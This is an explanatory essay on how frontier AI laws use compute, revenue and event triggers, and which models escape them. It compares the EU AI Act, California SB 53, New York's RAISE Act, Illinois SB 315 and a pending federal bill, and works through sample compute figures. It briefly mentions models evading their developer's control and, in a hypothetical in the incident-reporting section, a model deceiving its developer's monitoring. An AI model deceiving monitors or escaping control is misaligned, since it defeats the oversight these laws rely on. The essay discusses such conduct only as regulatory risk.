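# Fixed Triggers, Discretion and Uncovered Cases in Frontier AI Regulation

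## What triggers are and how a case can escape them

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that places duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It aims to prevent large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks without human supervision. Early measures include a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Several US states have since passed their own statutes. These laws do not apply to most AI models, so each needs a way to determine which models, companies or situations it covers. They usually use a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that makes an obligation apply once it is met. An uncovered case is a model, developer or use that poses the risk in question but meets none of the triggers,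 or only some of them.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, provides an example of a trigger. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, on whole numbers or decimals. The quotation is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws. A foundation model learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

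The sentence only defines a term. Other parts of the statute attach duties to that term, so that anyone releasing a new frontier model must, for instance, publish a transparency report about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls a threshold "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model is dangerous, so two people who disagree about the danger should still get the same answer.

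### Five kinds of condition

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the most common condition in AI law. Another is company size. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A poor measure of size can mislead. Bommasani and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by head count, while the same measure would catch huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI.

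Capability triggers depend on what a model can do. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, traces how the bill's definition changed from draft to draft.

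An estimated-risk trigger requires someone to judge how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A test score alone is not enough, because the judgment also depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards surround it. In a small example from SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

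That example also contains the remaining kind of trigger, the event. An event trigger imposes a duty when something happens, usually a release or an incident. Most provisions combine kinds of trigger. California's transparency report requirement, for example, depends on both compute and release.

The kinds of trigger differ in when anyone can know whether they are met, which Bommasani and colleagues call the determination time. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but test results require a finished model, and effects on the public appear only after release. The conditions closest to actual harm are therefore known last. It would be hard to use them to impose a duty about the handling of training data, because the developer would learn that it is covered only after release.

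### How to count training compute

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, corresponds instead to the car's speed. Heim (2024) notes in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that a developer can calculate total compute from either the model's specifications or records of hardware use.

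For many language models the calculation from specifications is short. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The six comes from the way training works. Each token passes forward through the network, at a cost of roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to correct the parameters, at about twice that cost. Two operations plus four make six.

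DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with parameters that anyone can download, makes a good worked example because its figures are public. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on any given token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. The active figure belongs in the formula, since idle parameters do no arithmetic. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise rates the model's efficiency as similar to that of a conventional one with 30 to 40 billion parameters. The result is

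6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a third of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of California's threshold of 10^26.

The choice of P matters far more here than the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows. The Commission states its formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so P is the total number of parameters. Someone who mistakenly used DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion in that formula would get 6.0 × 10^25, six times the European threshold.

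The Commission's other method uses hardware records and can serve as a check. It multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. *LLMs4All* reports that 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips ran for 55 days. For the closely related H100, the Commission uses a peak of 989 × 10^12 operations per second. Assuming the same peak for the H800, the two methods agree if the chips ran at about a third of it, which is an ordinary rate for a large training run.

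Laws also differ in which operations they count. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard, and most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from its main body of data. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission goes further and counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer discarded, but it excludes safety testing and failed experiments. These differences would change the answer for DeepSeek-V3 only if the additional work took about twice as many operations as the main run. The model is nearly two years old, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't indicate the size of open-weight models in 2026.

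### Rules, standards and discretion

Triggers are one of several kinds of legal tool, and disputes over uncovered cases are largely about which kind to use. A rule specifies in advance which facts matter and what follows from them. For example, under a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, a driver doing 55 on an empty road at noon breaks the rule, while one doing 45 in thick fog obeys it.

A standard is a requirement that conduct have some general quality, such as care, and people must work out what that means in each case. "Drive with the care that the conditions require" is a standard. A driver in fog has to decide how much care is enough, and a court may later disagree with her. Discretion is an official's power to choose whether to act. For example, a police officer has discretion if she may close a road when she judges it too icy.

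Standards and discretion are easy to confuse because both involve judgement. A standard binds the driver from the moment she starts the engine, whether or not an official is watching, while discretion leaves her free to use the road until the officer closes it. In AI law, the equivalent of the careful-driving standard is a general duty, such as a duty of reasonable care with no numerical trigger. The equivalent of the road closure is designation, an official decision that places a named model or company under duties it did not trigger automatically. An official who can designate a model or company that no trigger covers has residual discretion.

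Compute and revenue triggers are rules. A capability trigger is a rule if the law names a test and a pass mark. If the law describes the capability in general terms, the trigger is a standard, and, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes, later interpreters decide what meets it. The AI Act contains all three tools. Its 10^25 figure is a rule, though a developer may contest the presumption that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That criterion is closer to a standard, and the Commission expects the level to move as models improve. The Commission may also designate models that the figure missed.

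### Three ways to escape

The simplest way for a case to escape a trigger is to fall below its threshold. DeepSeek-V3 fell below both compute thresholds, although *LLMs4All* describes its benchmark results as level with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models of the time. Bommasani and colleagues listed its successor, DeepSeek-R1, among the frontier models of March 2025. A model below a compute threshold can clearly be as capable as leading models, though whether compute predicts danger is a separate question.

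Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, widens the gap between training compute and capability. Under the Commission's method, the smaller model's total need not include the compute used to train the larger one. California's legislators knew that a compute threshold would miss some cases. They wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

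A case can also escape a trigger that has two conditions by meeting only one of them. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $400 million last year. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a *large* one, so it must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, which sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do about them, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The statute's civil penalties also apply only to large developers.

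Which models a law covers therefore depends on whether its drafter joins the conditions with "and" or "or". The early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models of similar expected performance, which widened its reach. The final version covered models above 10^26 operations that *also* cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the cost condition made no difference in the short term, because any model above 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million. But as computing became cheaper, a developer could eventually have trained such a model for less, and the law would not have covered it even though it was no weaker than before.

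Finally, a case can escape a trigger by falling outside the category or event that the law names, wherever the numerical threshold is set. The Commission's guidelines place a model that can only play chess or forecast weather outside the Act's general-purpose category, even at 10^24 operations. That exclusion looks harmless, but a specialised model for designing proteins or viruses may also be too narrow to count as general-purpose and still be dangerous. To cover such models, the 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. When Heim wrote in April 2024, one model appeared to be above that threshold, and no publicly known model had reached the general threshold of 10^26.

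Triggers based on events leave similar gaps. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it and owes no transparency report. Theft of a model's weights, the parameters that make up the trained model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that had not yet killed or injured anyone would not trigger the 15-day reporting deadline.

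### What a law's silence can mean

When a case escapes a trigger, its legal position depends on how one interprets the statute's silence. One reading is that the legislature drew the line deliberately and permits whatever falls below it. Another is that the legislature settled only the clear cases and left the rest to general law and official judgement. Under the first reading, lawyers for a developer just below a threshold need only check the number, while under the second they must also ask whether the release is reasonable and whether an official might intervene.

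SB 53 supports a bit of both. Its findings state a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the bill encourages developers to report incidents with lesser models but doesn't require them to. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. They also replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers it covers with a yearly report to the Legislature recommending changes. All of this points to deliberate permission, at least in this statute.

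Yet SB 53 also provides that its duties add to, and do not replace, those under other law. Someone injured by an uncovered model could still sue for negligence, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court might treat the model's training compute as evidence that the harm was foreseeable. In California, then, general law still applies to an uncovered model, but officials gain little new power over it. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed.

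People disagree about what should govern uncovered cases, and there are five main positions. The first group would rely on fixed triggers alone, so a case below the line would carry no special duties until the legislature moved the line. The second group supports designation, which would let officials bring in a named model or company that the triggers missed. The third would place a general duty of care on developers and have courts or regulators judge their conduct, regardless of the operation count. The fourth would regulate the company as a whole instead of its individual models. The fifth would have developers write their own triggers in published safety frameworks and would legally require them to follow those frameworks.

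## What the laws in force require and of whom

Four laws set duties for developers of frontier models, and two of them already apply. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and developers can be fined for breaching them starting a year after that date. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

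New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaces the original article with one whose definitions match California's almost word for word. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, enacted as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws.

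| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model above 10^25 operations, presumed to pose systemic risk | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
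| California SB 53 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | All: basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for the daily penalty |
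| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same as New York | Attorney General; state emergency management agency for the daily penalty |

The states' compute threshold is ten times Europe's, so a model can trigger the EU's heaviest duties and none of the states'. The EU also has no revenue condition, so a small company whose model passes 10^25 operations has the same kinds of duty as a very large one.

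### What the three state laws share

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires a developer to get a licence before release or sets a maximum level of risk for a model. A large developer must publish a document explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, and then follow it.

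In California and New York, the law can cover a company before its model exists. The company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. From then on, for instance, it may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, though its transparency report isn't due until it releases the model.

A company that modifies someone else's model may not count as a frontier developer, even if the model counts as a frontier model. Suppose a developer releases the weights of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and another company spends 10^22 operations fine-tuning it to remove its safeguards. The modified model is still a frontier model, because the operations used in the original training run count toward its total. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use",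 and the second company has used a ten-thousandth of the threshold. On the natural reading, it has no duties under either law, even though it made the model more dangerous.

All three states use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the revenue test lags behind a company's growth. An independent company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 doesn't become large until January 2029, so it can operate at that size for up to a year with only the lighter duties. The test also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a start-up that belongs to a big technology group is large from the beginning.

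### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three states define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a risk, both foreseeable and material, that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

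- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

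The definition determines which risks a safety framework must address and which statements must not be misleading. It does not determine which companies are covered. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is covered even if the model is harmless, and one that trains a model with 10^25 is not covered even if the model is dangerous.

The definition is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of a catastrophe. If a model carried out 2,000 unsupervised frauds of $1 million each, victims would lose $2 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. A model that persuaded many people to harm themselves would fall outside all three kinds of conduct unless it had also escaped someone's control.

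California's law defines catastrophic risk more broadly in its whistleblower chapter than elsewhere. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the risk there can come from any foundation model, whatever its training compute. The law therefore protects a frontier developer's staff when they report danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company owes no transparency report on that model. Illinois's whistleblower protection is narrower because its law uses the frontier-model definition throughout. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

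### Which duties reach every developer in California

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These items do not include whether the developer tested for dangerous capabilities or what it found.

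Other duties apply regardless of revenue. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must tell employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents about their rights, and it may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities.

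Large developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Their transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

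Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting danger and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The $500 million threshold thus determines whether SB 53 gives the public any information about a model's dangers before something goes wrong. It also largely determines whether the duties have force, since a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty.

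The whistleblower chapter is an exception, since employees can enforce it against a frontier developer of any size. Employees who suffer retaliation can ask a court to order the developer to stop, and can recover legal fees if they win. Once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to the developer's action, the developer must prove that it had independent and legitimate reasons, by clear and convincing evidence, which is a demanding standard.

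### Where New York and Illinois depart from California

New York and Illinois require faster incident reports than California. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The starting point may matter as much as the length of the deadline. Suppose engineers find evidence in logs on 1 March that a model deceived its developer's monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, and they confirm it on 20 March. If the first logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York and Illinois reports would be due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it.

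Such deception is the only critical safety incident in any of the three statutes that doesn't require actual harm. A shorter deadline therefore gives officials earlier notice of deception, but no notice of a theft or loss of control that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

Large developers in New York and Illinois must also file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contact people. This duty applies if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly within the state, so it can apply before the model is released. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, with earlier renewal after a material change. Large developers also pay pro rata shares of the cost of administering both laws.

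The daily penalty for a missing statement applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines because of a drafting slip. It probably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since the statement requirement applies only to such developers, but a court might have to confirm this.

New York gives its new office within the Department of Financial Services more power than California gives any agency under SB 53. The office can write rules to implement New York's act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. A large developer that wants to change the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to notify the state. These powers affect what a covered company must do, but they don't let the office extend the act to a model trained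 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI, as well as the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed research computing project. A university model could therefore exceed the compute threshold without being subject to any of the act's duties.

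Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster. The duty to publish transparency reports begins with the rest of the act in 2027, but the duty to have a safety framework begins only in 2028. A large developer's report must summarise risk assessments made under its framework, so for a year, a developer without one could publish an Illinois report that contains little on risk. However, any large developer subject to California's law must already have a framework.

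### How European duties and penalties compare

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties on both safety and disclosure for models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks across the Union.

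A model can reach the upper level without passing the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* (online copy as of July 2026) classifies a model as posing systemic risk if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The 10^25 threshold therefore only changes who has the burden of proof. The developer of a model above it must show why the model is an exception, while someone must show that a model below it belongs in the class.

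Penalties differ even more than duties do. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Repeated violations add up, and New York and Illinois triple the maximum after the first violation, but the amounts remain small relative to the largest developers' revenue. The European maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, and for a company with €20 billion it comes to €600 million.

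No state lets private individuals collect these penalties. In California and Illinois, only the Attorney General can seek them. The New York and Illinois acts state that they create no private right to sue over violations. All three acts leave ordinary negligence claims open.

### The revoked order and the pending federal bill

The 10^26-operation threshold predates the state laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, another law firm's note, traces Illinois's threshold to the October 2023 US Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on models above that figure. The order also set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. It has since been revoked, and no US law in the comparison above has an equivalent threshold for those models.

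Congress has a bill that would create a federal system. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the states' revenue line with two higher tiers. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures both tiers over the preceding 36 months, with affiliates included:

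- a large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI;
- a very large frontier developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

Measuring spending as well as revenue would add some companies to the large-developer category and remove others. A company that earns $20 million a year and has spent $2 billion of investors' money on AI has only the basic duties under the state laws, but would be a large developer under the bill. A company that earns $600 million a year, mostly from other products, and has spent $400 million on AI over three years is a large developer under the state laws, but would be in the lowest federal tier. The bill would also apply its test every month, which would shorten the delay that a calendar-year test creates for fast-growing companies.

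The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, through an intermediary, while the state laws cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill might exclude a parent company that owns an AI developer directly, in which case the parent's revenue and spending would not count. This is probably an oversight, since direct ownership is the simplest form.

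The bill would require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Unlike the state laws, it would count the theft of a frontier model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would also need a safety framework, an annual audit and federal registration, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's co-sponsors. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A rule would determine which companies this last requirement covers, but the outside organisation would judge their conduct under a standard.

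The proposed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day are much higher than those in the states. A transparency report that came out 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the penalties.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, even one in internal use, after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary would have broad discretion, but only over models that meet the compute threshold. The Secretary could not use this section against a model trained with 10^25 operations, even if it posed an imminent risk.

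The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with compute below the threshold, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

If passed, the bill could also displace the state rules. According to Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification or incident reporting, and the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes. Laws of general application would still apply. The bill has not become law, so its thresholds are not in force.

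### Five test cases

The table shows these differences for specific models. For the three states, "basic duties" means the duties that apply to every frontier developer regardless of revenue.

| Case | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (pending) | 2023 US order (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. General model, 3 × 10^24 operations, performs near the frontier | General-purpose duties; systemic-risk duties only if its capabilities qualify or the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
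| B. Specialised biology model, 10^24 operations | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| C. General model, 2 × 10^26 operations, developer with $100 million annual revenue | Covered, including systemic-risk duties | Basic duties only | Basic duties; large-developer duties if AI spending reached $1 billion | Covered |
| D. Model above every line, internal use only | Depends on whether the use counts as placing it on the EU market | Covered, but no transparency report | Covered, but no transparency report | Covered |
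| E. General model, 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered, including systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Case A resembles DeepSeek-V3, which matched leading models of its time using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Among the jurisdictions in the table, only Europe could apply the heaviest duties to such a model because of its capabilities. But a model "near the frontier" may not qualify, because high-impact capabilities must match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the model falls slightly short, its developer has only the general-purpose duties, and some of those do not apply if the model is published under a free and open-source licence.

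In the United States, Case A meets none of the frontier triggers. A California whistleblower might still be protected, but only if the developer had also trained, or begun training, a different model above 10^26 operations. An employee of a company that makes only efficient models would have to rely on general employment law.

The biology model in Case B falls outside the state laws because it used only a hundredth of the threshold compute. It is probably also too narrow to be a foundation model, so lowering the threshold to 10^24 or below would probably not be enough to cover it. The European duties probably miss it too, because they apply only to general-purpose models. Only the revoked order had a trigger suited to this case, and the model exceeds it tenfold. The gap is awkward because assistance with biological weapons is among the first harms the state laws name.

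Case C shows how much a developer's duties can depend on the measure of company size. The developer owes only the basic duties in all three states, but the full systemic-risk duties in Europe. If its turnover were €100 million, the maximum European fine would be €15 million, because the cap is €15 million or 3% of turnover (here €3 million), whichever is higher.

Whether the same company would count as large under the FRONTIER Act depends on its spending, and the training run alone probably wouldn't reach the $1 billion threshold. If the company used H100 chips at a third of their peak speed, 2 × 10^26 operations would take about 170 million chip-hours and cost roughly $340 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The company would reach $1 billion only if it spent another $660 million over three years on salaries, experiments, safety testing and earlier models. That is plausible for a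 developer at the frontier, but not certain for one that had copied known methods cheaply.

In Case D the developer exceeds both the revenue and compute thresholds, so the state laws apply to it before any release. Its framework must cover internal use, and it must report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois also require the disclosure statement. The only regular information officials receive about internal risk is summaries of *any* assessment the developer has made. The framework must explain how the developer assesses these risks, and the developer can be penalized for breaking it, but the statutes don't prescribe how often it must test a model it never releases.

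If the developer in Case D had revenue below $500 million, most of these duties would not apply. It would not have to produce a framework, an internal-use summary or a disclosure statement, and the state might not learn that the model existed unless an incident occurred.

Case E falls between the European and American thresholds. The model's training used three times the compute that triggers Europe's presumption, but 30% of the states' threshold. The states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so the model could cross their threshold after release. If the developer used more than another 7 × 10^25 operations to improve the model, the total would pass 10^26. The developer would then have to publish a transparency report when it released the improved version, even if it had published nothing about the original.

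## The case for fixed triggers and nothing beyond them

People who would rely on fixed triggers alone accept that ordinary law on negligence and crime applies to models that don't meet the triggers. They would not let any official extend the frontier duties to such a model because it looks dangerous, and would leave the legislature to fill any gaps. Many of the best arguments for this position come from writers who don't fully accept it. They defend compute thresholds as a way to select models, but want somebody to exercise judgement about the models selected.

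### What a fixed line offers

A developer can work out before training whether the law will apply to it. Suppose it plans a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data. The standard formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations. This is below California's threshold of 10^26 and leaves 2.8 × 10^25 operations for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With 45 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.08 × 10^26, and the training run would make the company a frontier developer under the law.

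Heim and Leonie Koessler point out that developers make this estimate anyway, because a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and they want to budget for it accurately. Having the estimate early matters most for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

A compute threshold also leaves small firms alone, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a chip rental price they call optimistic. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, the larger run would cost about $170 million. Either amount is too high for a university laboratory or most start-ups.

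Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argues that small firms would fare worse without a threshold, because regulators would have to demand expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model and only the largest companies could afford them. This slightly overstates the advantage of thresholds, since a law could also exempt small developers by default and let an official name the exceptions.

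The protection for small firms weakens over time if nobody adjusts the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $7 million in 2031.

The argument about favouritism has become more pressing in 2026. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration in June effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. In its fuller blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

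If an official doesn't publish the criteria for a decision, a developer can't tell whether the official objected to its model or to its politics, and a court has little to review. Under a fixed trigger, officials can't choose which companies the law covers based on which ones they like.

Fixed triggers still leave some room for favouritism. An attorney general can sue one covered developer and ignore the same breach by its rival. A legislature can also set a trigger with a particular company in mind, although it has to do so in public and the trigger then applies to everyone in the same position.

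Courts can check a compute count more easily than most facts about a model. Heim and Koessler note that the companies supplying computing power could confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model's design or training data. A judge could compare the developer's figure with its invoices, while a dispute over reasonable care would probably need competing experts.

But even when it is clear who is covered, it may not be clear whether they complied. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and regulators can't tell from records of chip use whether a statement misled anyone. To be consistent, a defender of fixed rules would have to write the duties as rules too.

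The democratic argument for leaving the gaps to the legislature is that elected representatives should decide who bears new duties, since these cost companies money and may delay useful products. The disadvantage is delay. For example, the RAISE Act's duties begin more than a year after the governor signed it. A milder version of the position would let a regulator revise the threshold on a fixed schedule, as ARI proposes. The regulator would have some discretion, but could use it only to change the threshold for everyone in advance, so most of the protection against favouritism would remain.

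### Whether rules are cheaper

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compared rules and standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, legislators do that work once, before anyone acts. It is expensive because they have to learn which facts make conduct dangerous and write them into the law. With a standard such as reasonable care, they postpone the work. Each developer that wants to know what the standard requires has to pay for advice, and a court has to settle the question if a dispute arises.

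The cost of a rule therefore rises slowly with the number of cases, while the cost of a standard rises quickly, so a rule is cheaper when the same situation recurs often. A speed limit is worth setting in advance because it applies to millions of drivers every day. If a situation is rare, or each case differs from the last, legislators may spend resources settling questions that hardly ever come up.

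Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that a court will define only after they have acted. A rule can therefore improve conduct as well as save legal fees.

He also separates the choice between rules and standards from that between simple and complex law. The 2023 executive order included an extra threshold for biological models, which closed a gap and made its triggers more complex, but both thresholds were still rules. So a critic must show both that a single compute threshold misses dangerous models and that adding more thresholds wouldn't fix the problem without undue burden.

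A small calculation with invented figures shows how this applies to frontier AI. Suppose an accurate rule costs $20 million to research and write, and $0.1 million to apply to each release. A standard costs $2 million to write, but $1 million per release in advice, expert evidence and occasional litigation. For n releases, the rule is cheaper when

20 + 0.1n < 2 + n

which means n must exceed 20. With eight frontier releases a year, the rule pays for itself after two and a half years, provided that it is still a good rule by then.

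| Assumption | Releases covered | Cost of rules | Cost of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar releases; the rule lasts four years | 32 | $23.2 million | $34 million |
| Similar releases; the rule lasts two years | 16 | $21.6 million | $18 million |
| Four kinds of release, each needing its own rule; the rules last four years | 32 | $83.2 million | $34 million |

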